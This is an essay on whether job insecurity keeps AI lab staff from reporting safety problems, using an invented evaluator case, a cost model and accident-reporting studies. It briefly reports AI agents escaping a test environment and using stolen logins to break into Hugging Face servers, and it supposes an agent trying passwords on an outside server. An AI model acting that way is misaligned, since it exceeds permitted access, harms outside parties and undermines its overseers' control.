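# Job insecurity and the reporting of safety problems in AI research teams

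## What a safety report is in an AI lab, and what job insecurity means

A safety report, in a company that builds AI models, is an account of a model failure, a shortcut in testing or a risky incident, given to someone who can act on it. It may be a form sent to a compliance office or a remark in a meeting. Companies depend on such reports because the people who train and test a model often see trouble first, and managers, directors and regulators learn most of what they know from those people. Since about 1950 researchers have studied why employees keep bad news from their superiors, and one suspected reason is fear of losing their jobs. The question has been under discussion in AI since October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say the company punished them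 for outspokenness or for work with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

### An invented case, and what there is to report

The following case is invented. Two days before a new model goes on sale, an evaluator at an AI company checks the launch document. Its table of safety results shows how often the model refused to help with weapons and how well it did on hacking tasks. She sees from the file names that the results come from a three-week-old checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Engineers have kept training the model since then, and nobody has rerun the tests on the version about to ship. The document refers only to "the model", without specifying the version. The evaluator does not know whether the later training changed anything that matters, or whether her manager already knows.

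Developers sometimes test one version of a model and release another. In the system card for its o1 model (the document on testing published with a release), OpenAI (2024) stated that outside testers and its own dangerous-capability evaluations had used a "near-final" checkpoint, while most other safety tests used the released version. The company said the later changes were small improvements in formatting and instruction following, and judged that the earlier results still applied. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* contains a similar disclosure for a smaller set of tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a former technical employee who called testing checkpoints bad practice. It also cited OpenAI's reply that the checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models.

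Readers of those two system cards can see which version OpenAI tested and dispute the company's judgement, but the evaluator's launch document omits the version. This omission is an evaluation shortcut, which is a departure from a model's planned or claimed testing that makes the result less trustworthy.

Suppose instead that she reruns the tests on the shipping version, and it gives detailed help with a weapon that the checkpoint had refused to discuss. That is a model failure. Or suppose the model, working as an agent that carries out tasks by itself, finds an open network connection during the rerun and starts trying passwords on another company's server. That is a risky incident. If she cuts the connection before any password works, it is also a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes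 how OpenAI's agents went further in July 2026, escaping the environment where OpenAI was testing them and using stolen login details to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Companies' written policies invite reports like this. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) includes unsafe outputs and gaps in "alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" among its examples of AI safety concerns (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, lists "discrepancies between public claims and internal practices" among reportable matters, which closely fits the evaluator's finding.

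How a company classifies the finding affects what happens next. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its testing policies as misconduct. The report goes to an investigator, and the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days. OpenAI treats a gap in the launch process as an AI safety concern. Its compliance team then checks whether the right decision makers had enough information, but OpenAI expressly does not consider this review a formal investigation. The evaluator cannot yet tell which category fits, because that depends on whether somebody left the version number out on purpose.

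### Whom the evaluator can tell

The closest person she could tell is the teammate who compiled the table, who might correct it within the hour. Her manager can hold the document back or order new tests. The company's safety team can judge whether three weeks of training are likely to have changed the results. OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in these ordinary ways first, reasoning that judging such concerns takes a lot of context. Complaining to a colleague who has no say over the document would not count as a report, because that colleague can't act on it.

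Researchers can also report safety problems through formal channels. OpenAI runs a reporting line that accepts anonymous reports, and its compliance team can pass a concern to senior leadership, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to a committee of the board. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, a separate forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for violations of the company's own safety commitments. Anonymous reporting, in which nobody knows who reported, differs from confidential reporting, in which the receiver may know the name but keeps it from the employer or the regulator. Anonymity can offer less protection in a small team. If only three people had access to the file names, an anonymous message about them narrows the search to those three.

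Staff can also take reports outside the company, to regulators. OpenAI's policy lists the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline as one option and allows staff to use it without telling the company. Reporting to outside evaluators is more awkward, because the company itself may have let them in. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI allowed researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine internal records. An employee who deals with such visitors has to judge which disclosures are part of the job and which the company would treat as a leak.

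The press is the last channel for a report, and staff who use it have the least protection. OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct. In the European appendix to its policy, it notes that the law there may protect a public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when a report to the company or an authority has not led to appropriate action in the required time. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) covers a June 2024 open letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a similar protection across the industry, so that companies would not retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

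In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025), a journalist with long experience of whistleblowers writes that they usually raise a concern informally, more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach reporters or legislators. But a journalist meets only the people who got that far. The people who matter most here are those who gave up after one talk with a manager or never spoke to one.

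### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

Scholars of organisations call raising a problem "voice". *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) describes upward voice as voluntarily communicating suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone in a higher position, and silence as withholding them. From here on, voice means raising a problem with anyone who could act on it, and silence means knowingly withholding it. An evaluator who looks at the file names, understands the problem and tells no one is therefore silent, while one who never looks at them is uninformed.

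Silence of this kind seems to be common. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and 34 could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise with a boss an issue they thought important. The most frequent subject was the performance of a colleague or superior, and about a third had kept quiet about problems in how the organisation worked. The evaluator's finding fits both categories, because it concerns a process and implies that somebody cut a corner. One man at a non-profit organisation described a situation very like hers: "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". The interviewees were part-time business students who had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, so the proportion should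 not be taken as an estimate for workers in general.

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger outside the normal chain of command, often to a regulator, the press or the public. If the evaluator tells her manager, that counts as voice and as a safety report but not as whistleblowing, while a call to the Attorney General's hotline counts as all three. Publications define these terms differently. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* separates reports inside an organisation from external whistleblowing, and Morrison's 2022 review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, excludes both external whistleblowing and talk among peers from voice. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *The Sound of Silence* uses "whistleblowing", "speaking up" and "voice" interchangeably. A finding about whistleblowers may therefore concern people who called a newspaper in one publication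 and people who spoke to their boss in another.

### Fear for the job, fear of punishment, and other reasons to keep quiet

Job insecurity is a worker's belief that she may lose her job, whatever the cause. Sora, Höge and colleagues (2023), in *The Construct of Job Insecurity at Multiple Levels*, stress that the belief is subjective and uncertain. If a company announces that it will cut a tenth of its staff, an evaluator may worry about losing her job while a colleague on the same contract does not. She is insecure and he is not, although researchers who measure insecurity by type of contract, as some do, would score them the same. A third colleague who already has a leaving date is not insecure in this sense either, because he knows he will lose his job and can prepare for it.

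Fear of retaliation is the belief that the employer would harm someone for making a report. The evaluator might expect to be laid off but be certain that nobody would hold a report about the checkpoint against her. She would then be insecure without fearing retaliation, and her insecurity alone would give her no reason to keep quiet, since she thinks reporting would not change her chances of being laid off. A famous researcher whom every rival would hire might be confident of keeping his job but convinced that the launch team would exclude him if he made a report. The two beliefs combine when the evaluator suspects that the managers who choose whom to lay off will remember who delayed the launch.

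Retaliation covers more than dismissal. OpenAI's definition includes demotion, reduced responsibilities and a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A poor review a month after the evaluator's report could be retaliation or performance management, and the evaluator would find it hard to prove which.

Most US workers are employed at will, which means their employer may dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The employer need not show that a worker performed badly, so a dismissal for reporting a safety problem can look like any other to outsiders. Most OpenAI staff are employed at will, according to Transformer, and could also lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them.

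*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, meaning confidence that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. It differs from closeness, since members of a close-knit team may avoid disagreeing with each other. It can also vary between teams in the same workplace. In Edmondson's earlier research at a hospital, a nurse in one team said that you are "never afraid" to tell the nurse manager about a drug error, while a nurse in another said, "You get put on trial!"

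An evaluator can fear retaliation even if her team has psychological safety. Her teammates might thank each other for catching mistakes, while she believes that an executive three levels up would have her removed for delaying a launch. If nobody could dismiss her and her colleagues sneered at basic questions, she would not fear retaliation, but her team would lack psychological safety.

Futility is the belief that a report would change nothing. For example, an evaluator with a safe job and kind colleagues may be unafraid to report a problem but say nothing because she knows the chief executive has already announced the launch date. Researchers disagree about how much this belief matters compared with fear. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, from a professional society of workplace psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy keeps more people quiet than fear does. Edmondson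 expected people to admit errors if they thought their team would not reject them and could use the information. But in her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, confidence in the team's abilities had no association with learning behaviour, such as discussing errors, once she took psychological safety into account. The two results may not conflict, because a team can be confident in its own abilities and still believe that management will ignore it.

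### The argument in four premises

The claim that job insecurity makes AI less safe by keeping staff quiet needs all of the following to hold, at least roughly:

1. Staff at AI companies believe that a report could cost them their job.
2. That belief makes them report less.
3. The missing reports would have told the company something it did not know, and someone would have acted on them.
4. Evidence from medicine and aviation is a sound guide to AI labs.

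Premise 1 is about what staff believe, so it could be true at a company that has never punished anyone. Surveys of AI staff are the most direct evidence on it, while past dismissals and the rules written by companies and legislators are indirect evidence. The AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for better reporting channels, says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies. This gives the premise some support, but employees who have never read a policy are not necessarily afraid.

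Premise 2 is harder to test, because silence leaves no record. The main evidence comes from studies that compare workers with secure and insecure jobs in other industries, and from research on nurses and doctors who hesitate to speak up. These studies have to separate fear of dismissal from other reasons for silence. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed most often said they feared being seen in a bad light and so damaging relationships they valued, a fear that guaranteed employment would do little to reduce.

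Under-reporting, the gap between events that happen and events people report, does harm only if the missing reports would have been worth having, which is why the argument needs premise 3. In the invented case, the head of evaluations may have knowingly chosen the old checkpoint after checking that the later training was trivial. The evaluator's report would then add only a reminder to mention this in the document. OpenAI's procedure allows for this outcome, since the compliance team may conclude that the right people have already made the decision. Evidence on premise 3 comes from what hospitals and airlines learned from the reports they received, and from warnings that AI companies received and reportedly ignored.

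The argument depends on premise 4 wherever direct evidence from AI companies is missing. A nurse who reports a wrong dose and a pilot who reports a wrong altitude are often reporting their own mistakes. The pilot may do so under a just culture, a rule that recklessness and deliberate violations are punished but honest errors are not. The evaluator would be reporting a colleague's choice, made under a commercial deadline, about a product whose details are trade secrets. Deciding how much of the older evidence applies to her requires comparing the three kinds of workplace and the laws that protect people who report in each.

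## How fear of losing a job could stop a report

The evaluator in the invented case knows that the launch document rests on tests of an old checkpoint, and has two days to decide whether to tell anyone. Her choice can be written as a comparison between what she expects to gain by reporting and what she expects to lose. She reports if

q × B > Δp × L + S

Here q is the chance that her report causes a change, and B is what that change is worth to her, including any value she puts on the safety of strangers. Δp ("delta p") is how much reporting raises her chance of dismissal, and L is what she would lose if dismissed. S is the social penalty, such as the annoyance of colleagues whose launch she delays. All of these are her own estimates, so an unfounded fear of dismissal counts as much as a justified one.

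This inequality is an explanatory model and is not based on measurements. Few people put a dollar figure on a colleague's annoyance, and the figures below are invented. The inequality also leaves out punishments short of dismissal, such as demotion, each of which would need its own term. Milliken and colleagues, drawing on their 40 interviews, similarly likened the choice to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by how likely it seems, but they warned that this misses the role of emotion. According to research they cite, frightened people more readily remember things that match their fear, and may then overestimate the odds of a bad outcome. An evaluator who did so would put too large a Δp into the inequality.

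### Three ways general insecurity could enter

Let p0 be the evaluator's chance of losing her job if she says nothing. Her job is insecure if p0 is high, but p0 does not appear in the inequality. If B, q, L and S stay the same, general insecurity can affect her decision only by changing Δp. Whether it changes Δp depends on how the risk from reporting combines with the existing risk.

Suppose first that a report multiplies her existing risk of losing her job. This could happen if her managers are choosing whom to lay off and count the report against her in close decisions. Say the report multiplies her risk by 1.5, and she would lose $2 million in pay and shares. If p0 is 1%, the report raises her risk to 1.5%, so Δp is half a percentage point and the expected cost is $10,000. If p0 is 10%, the report raises her risk to 15% and the expected cost is $100,000, ten times as much, even though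 her manager is no more vindictive.

Reporting could also endanger her job for reasons unrelated to layoffs. For example, an executive might have her removed for embarrassing him. This independent risk, h, matters only if she would otherwise have kept her job, so Δp = h × (1 − p0). With h at 2%, the expected cost is $39,600 when p0 is 1% and $36,000 when p0 is 10%. Insecurity slightly lowers the expected cost of reporting here, because she was already less likely to keep her job.

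If she is certain to lose her job anyway, reporting can't raise her chance of dismissal, so Δp is zero. The multiplier has to shrink before that point because no probability can exceed 100%. At a p0 of 80%, for example, a report can add at most 20 percentage points.

| Chance of dismissal without a report (p0) | Expected cost if a report multiplies the risk by 1.5 | Expected cost if a report adds an independent 2% risk |
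|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $39,600 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $36,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 |

Suppose she gives her report a 10% chance of getting the tests rerun, values the rerun at $600,000 and puts the social cost at $10,000. The left side of the inequality is then $60,000. With a multiplied risk, the right side is $20,000 when p0 is 1%, so she reports, and $110,000 when p0 is 10%, so she keeps quiet. With the independent risk, she reports in both situations.

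The way a company cuts jobs should affect reporting more than the number it cuts. Suppose managers rank 100 evaluators by performance and plan to dismiss the bottom ten, and an unwelcome report lowers its author's rank by five places. Someone ranked 50th would drop to 55th and keep her job, but someone ranked 88th would drop to 93rd and lose hers. The person ranked last would lose her job either way. Since few people know their exact rank, many who think they are near the cutoff would have reason to keep quiet. If the company instead closes the whole team, reporting a problem doesn't affect who leaves, so fear of dismissal gives nobody a reason to keep quiet. Layoffs by ranking should therefore silence more people, even though closing the team eliminates more jobs.

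The prediction depends on managers marking people down for awkward reports, and there is some evidence that they do. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) ran one field study and two experiments, and found that managers rated employees who spoke up in more challenging ways as worse performers than those who spoke up in supportive ways. This doesn't show how the challengers would have been rated had they said nothing. However, a report that a launch document is misleading is hard to phrase supportively.

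A real closure may be less simple than the one in the example. If managers can move a few people from the closed team to other teams, staff are competing for places again, and a report could count against them. Severance pay and a good reference may also depend on leaving quietly. If many AI companies are cutting staff at once, a new job is harder to find, which raises L. The evaluator may then become more cautious about reporting even though her p0 has not changed.

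### Futility and social cost

Fear of dismissal is only one reason people stay silent, and the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed named several others at least as often. Interviewees could give more than one reason. Twelve of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 feared damaging a relationship, and 10 thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. Nine feared retaliation or punishment, which included missed promotions as well as lost jobs. Eight did not want to embarrass or hurt somebody else. Thirteen mentioned something about themselves, such as inexperience or low rank. The interviewees were fairly young, which may have made that answer more common than it would be among senior researchers.

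A sense of futility lowers q. If the evaluator thinks there is no chance of a rerun, the left side is zero however much she cares about the result, and any downside to reporting is enough to keep her quiet. A guarantee against dismissal would not help unless it removed every remaining downside. Reporting can seem futile even when the manager is not contemptuous. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet about something, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. An evaluator who assumes the head of evaluations already knows about the checkpoint may reasonably conclude that her own report would add nothing.

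In the inequality, a rise in q can offset a rise in Δp, but people may not trade one against the other so neatly. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, argue that speaking up and withholding are separate behaviours, not opposite ends of one scale. They found that the belief that one can make a difference was more closely related to how much people spoke up, while psychological safety was more closely related to how much they withheld. If that holds in AI labs, staff at a company that visibly acts on reports might make more suggestions but still hide the findings they are afraid to report.

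Some descriptions of silence don't separate futility from fear. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. But an employee who feels powerless may believe that nobody will listen (low q), that nobody will protect her (high Δp), or both, and a company would have to respond differently to each belief.

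Fear of social harm is also hard to separate from fear of losing the job. One woman at a consulting firm told Milliken and colleagues that she was not worried about promotion, but asked, "will I become an outcast in the family?" A man in financial services had watched a company push out a co-worker and said nothing, because he felt he "would be fired or fall out of favor". One kind of harm can also lead to the other. Milliken and colleagues speculate that once people see someone as a troublemaker, they treat her next question as more trouble. They may then leave her out of discussions and stop helping her, so that her work gets worse and her career suffers. In a company that ranks its staff, an evaluator who says she is only worried about her reputation may have good reason to worry about her job too.

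The social penalty, S, probably depends on what she has to say. *The Social Aftershocks of Voice* (2022) reports three studies of how people feel after speaking up. People tended to feel proud after offering an idea for improvement, and anxious about their standing with others after raising a problem. Nearly all safety reports raise problems. The evaluator could present hers as an idea, for instance by proposing that every launch document give a version number. That might lower S, but readers could then miss that this particular document is wrong.

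### Beliefs that nobody tests

So far the evaluator has been weighing whether to speak up, but many people who keep quiet may never weigh the decision at all. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) use the title's term for assumptions that employees rarely question about which remarks to a superior are dangerous or out of place. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that these beliefs held people back even from suggestions meant to help the company. They then used surveys to see whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and developed measures of five of them. The measures helped predict silence beyond what other known factors could explain.

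*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a post on the blog From the pages, lists the five beliefs: the boss will take criticism personally, one needs solid data or a solution before speaking, one should not go over the boss's head, one should not embarrass the boss, and speaking up harms a career. Only the last is directly about the job. The belief about solid data closely fits the evaluator's situation. She does not know whether three weeks of further training changed anything, and she could find out only by running the very tests she would be reporting as missing. If she waits for proof before speaking up, the model will already be on sale.

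These beliefs are "implicit" in that people stop checking them. Knoll, Neves and colleagues explain in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that employees can often describe such a belief when asked, but do not notice that it influences what they do. Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn the beliefs early, from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll and colleagues think that workplaces teach them too. After a team has repeatedly seen a manager react badly to questions and talked it over at lunch, its members keep quiet without discussing it. Knoll and colleagues studied 696 employees in 129 teams and found that members of the same team or organisation tended to share such beliefs. The shared beliefs helped to explain people's motives for silence even after the researchers allowed for how open the managers seemed.

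The Δp in the inequality may therefore be an outdated estimate. An evaluator who learned at a previous employer that critics get fired may still believe this at a lab where it is false, and because she never reports anything, she never finds out. The belief may also keep her from making the calculation at all. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Someone who feels this way might truthfully say in a survey that she does not fear dismissal. A new policy against retaliation would probably have little effect on her for some time.

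### Overload and failure to notice

Job insecurity could also reduce reporting by making people less likely to notice problems. The evaluator found the old checkpoint because she looked at the file names. If she had spent the week covering for laid-off colleagues or wondering whether she would be next, she might have checked only that the table was complete. She would not have known there was anything to report, so no value of q or Δp would describe what had happened. This would hurt safety in the same way as silence does. Protecting people who report would not fix it, but lighter workloads or an automatic check on version numbers might.

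The related evidence is indirect and concerns burnout. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* combined 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found that people who kept quiet more and spoke up less tended to be more burnt out. The correlation was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Exhausted people may lack the energy to raise problems, but keeping problems to oneself may also be exhausting, and a bad manager could cause both. The studies measured whether people spoke up or held back, not whether they had noticed a fault.

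### Leaving instead of reporting

A researcher whom other companies want to hire has less to fear from being fired. If a rival would pay the evaluator nearly as much, L might fall from $2 million to $200,000. With p0 at 10% and the multiplier at 1.5, the expected cost of reporting then drops from $100,000 to $10,000. By this reasoning, AI researchers with good offers should be unusually outspoken.

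But the same offer also makes it easier to leave. In *Exit and voice* (2008), the economist Albert Hirschman defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. Looking back on the theory in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had treated exit as generally costless except where people felt loyalty, and voice as typically taking time, effort and perhaps money, a comparison that had favored exit.

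A job offer reduces the expected loss from resigning more than the expected loss from reporting, because someone who resigns gives up L for certain, while someone who reports loses it with probability Δp. If Δp is 5%, an offer that cuts L by $1.8 million reduces the expected loss from resigning by the full $1.8 million, but the expected loss from reporting by only $90,000. An evaluator who was too frightened to report may now feel able to, but the offer makes leaving easier by much more. One woman at an internet consulting firm told Milliken and colleagues, "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up", and added that many of them quit.

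Companies may be content for employees to leave instead of reporting a problem. In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, Hirschman wrote that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to leave a limited way out for people "whose voice might be uncomfortable". A manager who finds an evaluator tiresome could be relieved when a rival hires her, even though an AI company is not a monopoly. The company then loses her report on the checkpoint and whatever she would have found in the next model.

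Hirschman did not regard leaving and voice as mutually exclusive, however. A company that fears losing a valued researcher may take her complaint more seriously, which raises q. She may also report on her way out, when dismissal no longer threatens her. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (2021), on users of public health services, sets out the rival hypotheses that more alternatives reduce voice and that voice is lowest where people have no choice. For AI staff, the balance may depend on what they value. If B is large because an evaluator cares about what this particular model does to the public, a job elsewhere is no substitute for getting it fixed. Hirschman also came to think that the burden of voice can turn into a benefit. For someone who experiences it that way, S would be negative, and she might report even with little hope of success.

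### Observations that would separate the explanations

A low number of reports is consistent with all of these explanations, but it could also mean that little has gone wrong. Telling these possibilities apart requires changing a single term and seeing whether people report more.

Suppose a company promised a randomly chosen half of its evaluation teams that nobody in them would lose their job for two years, and the staff believed it. If fear of dismissal had been keeping them quiet, those teams should start reporting more, with the largest increase among people who had the most to lose. If they had kept quiet because they thought reporting was futile, the promise should make little difference, but they should report more when managers explain what they changed in response to each report. An anonymous reporting line would be a poorer test because it lowers both the risk of dismissal and the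 risk of upsetting colleagues, so either could explain a rise in reports.

How much a report harms an evaluator's relationships at work should depend on whom it embarrasses. If that harm is the main obstacle to reporting, an evaluator with a guaranteed job would still hesitate to report a shortcut taken by a teammate she eats lunch with, but would readily report the same shortcut by a team she never meets. An evaluator's fear of dismissal should depend more on power than on friendship, and be strongest when the person who took the shortcut can influence her next performance review.

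A company could test whether people notice problems at all by planting a harmless discrepancy in a draft launch document and later asking staff, in confidence, whether they saw it. Those who missed it stayed quiet because they had nothing to report. The company could ask those who saw it why they said nothing, but it would need to treat their answers with some caution, since people who stay silent because of a belief they no longer examine may afterwards give whichever reason sounds most sensible.

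## Evidence from other workplaces that insecure workers report less

Premise 2 is that people who fear for their jobs report less. Some of the researchers cited below asked workers how secure they felt and which accidents they had not reported. Others followed accident records through recessions, or compared US states before and after a change in the law or in unemployment benefits. None could run the experiment imagined earlier, in which a company promises job security to randomly chosen teams. Most of them studied people who report their own injuries or hazards at their own workplace.

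### Asking workers about accidents they hid

The psychologist Tahira Probst has studied job insecurity and safety for more than two decades, and Washington State University's *Workplace Safety Publications* lists dozens of her studies. In the study closest to premise 2, Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013) surveyed 786 employees of 24 organisations in the United States and 563 employees of 20 organisations in Italy, all in industries where safety is crucial. They asked employees how insecure they felt, how many accidents they had had in the past year, and how many of those they had reported to the company. Employees who felt secure had reported almost all of their accidents. Those who felt less secure had more accidents and left more of them unreported. Accidents were less common in Italy, but the number left unreported rose with insecurity in both countries.

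All of this came from a single questionnaire, so the survey cannot show what caused what. A worker who has had three accidents and hidden two may feel insecure because of the accidents. A harsh or careless employer could also cause the insecurity, the accidents and the underreporting. Part of the widening gap may exist only because the insecure workers had more accidents to hide. If everyone hid one accident in five, a worker with ten accidents would hide two and a worker with five would hide one, although both were equally willing to report. The answers may also be inaccurate, because the survey asked about a whole year, and Probst, in *Safety and Insecurity* (2004), cites research suggesting that people recall workplace accidents accurately for only about four weeks.

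Pressure to produce could also explain the result. A company that has cut staff may expect the remaining workers to produce as much as before, and a worker with a quota may skip the accident form because it takes time, not because he fears dismissal. *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate* (Lee, Tomas and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that linked production pressure to under-reporting. The study surveyed 176 US workers twice, a month apart. Workers under more production pressure had more lapses of attention and memory, and so did those whose colleagues worried about losing valued features of their jobs. Workers with more lapses had more injuries. This is consistent with insecure staff missing problems because they are distracted, though the study did not measure reporting.

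### Insecure workers who became more careful

Studies disagree about whether job insecurity harms safety. Parker, Axtell and Turner (2001) followed 161 employees of a glass manufacturer over time. They expected insecure employees to work less safely but found that they worked more safely. Probst and Brubaker (2001) studied food-processing plants and found that insecure employees knew less about safety, were less motivated to follow the rules and had more accidents.

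Probst suggests the two groups of workers were responding to what their employers seemed to reward. The glass company was running safety campaigns and new training, so employees had reason to think safe work would help them keep their jobs if layoffs came. The food plants had cut jobs but still expected the same output, and safety played no clear part in deciding who left.

To test this explanation, Probst surveyed 136 production workers at one manufacturer in the Pacific Northwest. They answered 16 questions about the "safety climate", meaning how important safety seemed to be in the company's priorities, communication, training and procedures. Among workers who thought the climate was weak, those with less secure jobs followed safety rules less and had more accidents, near misses and injuries. Among workers who thought it was strong, these relationships were weaker or absent. The survey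 covered only one company and relied on workers' own accounts at a single point in time. However, an earlier laboratory experiment by Probst supports the idea that insecurity can cause unsafe work. Participants she threatened with layoffs broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work than those with secure positions.

If insecure workers do whatever they think will keep them employed, they might report more at a company that visibly rewards reporting. Reporting would then lower their chance of dismissal, making Δp in the earlier inequality negative. The glass-factory study does not show this, because Parker and colleagues measured how safely people worked, not whether they reported problems. Wearing goggles makes a worker look reliable, but reporting a cut hand may make him look careless. A campaign against accidents could therefore lead workers to wear goggles more often but report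 fewer of their injuries.

Probst's 2004 survey offers weak evidence that insecure workers conceal accidents. Workers who felt less secure recalled more near misses (a correlation of 0.32). But Probst asked only about accidents they had reported to a supervisor, and the correlation between insecurity and the number of those accidents was just 0.15, too weak to rule out chance. The insecure workers may have had more accidents and reported only some of them. With 136 people, though, the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance.

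### Comparing fatal and non-fatal accidents

Economists have tried to detect under-reporting without relying on workers to admit it. They start from the old observation that recorded workplace accidents tend to fall in recessions. One explanation is that work becomes safer because factories run fewer hours at a slower pace. Another is that injured workers don't report their injuries because they think their employer would hold a report against them and they know a new job would be hard to find.

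Fatal accidents help to separate the two explanations because a death is harder to hide than a sprained wrist. Suppose a region records 1,000 minor accidents and ten deaths in a good year, and 900 minor accidents in a recession. Deaths should fall to about nine if work has become a tenth safer, but stay at ten if workers are hiding a tenth of their injuries.

Boone and van Ours (2006) made this comparison with annual figures from the mostly rich countries of the OECD. According to the summary in *Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011), non-fatal accidents fell as unemployment rose, but fatal accidents seemed unrelated to the state of the labour market. In *Workplace Accidents and Workplace Safety*, Palali and van Ours (2017) added road accidents to the comparison, using data on 15 EU countries from 1995 to 2012. They also concluded that workers are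 less likely to report a non-fatal accident when unemployment is high.

Palali and van Ours also compared accidents at work with accidents on the way to work in Italy and Spain, and concluded that temporary workers probably under-report. The journey to work is a useful comparison because a temporary worker may get more dangerous tasks than a permanent colleague but travels on the same roads. A temporary contract is only a rough measure of insecurity, however, because someone who has already arranged to leave has much less reason to hide an injury than someone hoping for a renewal.

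Comparing fatal with non-fatal accidents works only if both respond to the pace of work in the same way. A quiet factory might have fewer back strains from hurried lifting but just as many electrocutions. Deaths are also so rare that researchers could miss a small change. In 2004, the 15 countries in the EU before that year's enlargement had 3.8 deaths per 100,000 workers, compared with about 3,200 accidents per 100,000 that led to more than three days' absence. National figures also cannot show who kept an accident out of the records. Employers may have a reason to discourage reports in a bad year, because in some insurance systems each claim raises the premium.

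### Whether employers dismiss workers who report accidents

Boone and colleagues (2011) used Austrian records that link individual workers to their employers and to reported accidents. They followed 205,170 male manual workers aged 25 to 49 at 1,256 large manufacturing firms between 2000 and 2006. They classed an accident as severe if it led to a hospital stay, a disability pension or death, and as moderate if it led at most to some days at home. The men reported 64,080 accidents, of which about 60,000 were moderate.

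They began with a simple model. A firm has two workers and a probability δ ("delta") of losing orders and having to dismiss one of them. If neither has reported an accident, or both have, the firm chooses at random, so each faces a risk of δ/2. If only one has reported, the firm dismisses him, because it expects him to have more accidents and would otherwise have to pay to make his work safer. Being the only one to report therefore doubles a worker's risk, from δ/2 to δ. Reporting adds more risk when layoffs are more likely, as with the multiplied risk in the earlier inequality. The benefit of reporting is that the firm makes his work safer if he keeps his job. That matters more to him if the injury was bad, so the model predicts that expected layoffs mainly suppress reports of less serious accidents.

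The records support the assumption that reporting is risky. In any given month, workers who had reported an accident in the past year were 0.15 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs, an increase of about a fifth over the average monthly risk of 0.75%. Boone and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between workers and between firms, such as clumsiness or poor management, that could lead to both accidents and dismissals. They found the increase for moderate accidents but not for severe ones, perhaps because more than half of the severe accidents caused permanent disability, and Austrian law gives seriously disabled workers extra protection from dismissal.

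It is less clear that reporting caused the dismissals. Boone and colleagues could not see accidents that workers had hidden, so they could not compare injured men who reported with injured men who kept quiet. An employer may dismiss a man because his injury has slowed him. The records also do not separate dismissals from resignations. Boone and colleagues counted a man as fired if he stopped working without retiring or moving to another firm, which would include some who quit.

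Boone and colleagues then examined whether workers report less when their employer is shedding staff. When a firm's monthly dismissal rate rose by 1.9 percentage points, a typical variation in the data, its workers became 2.1% less likely to report a moderate accident. This is a small effect, given that the average dismissal rate was only 1.3%. They found no statistically significant effect for severe accidents, and took the contrast as strong support for their theory, since severe injuries are hard to conceal. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the estimate for severe accidents, relative to how rare they are, is also a fall of about 2%, but with a margin of error too wide to exclude zero.

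### Changing the cost of losing a job

Firms laying off workers differ in many ways from other firms, as countries in recession do from other countries. A change in unemployment benefits is a better test because it makes losing a job more or less costly without directly changing how dangerous the work is or how vindictive the managers are. It changes L in the earlier inequality but not the chance of dismissal.

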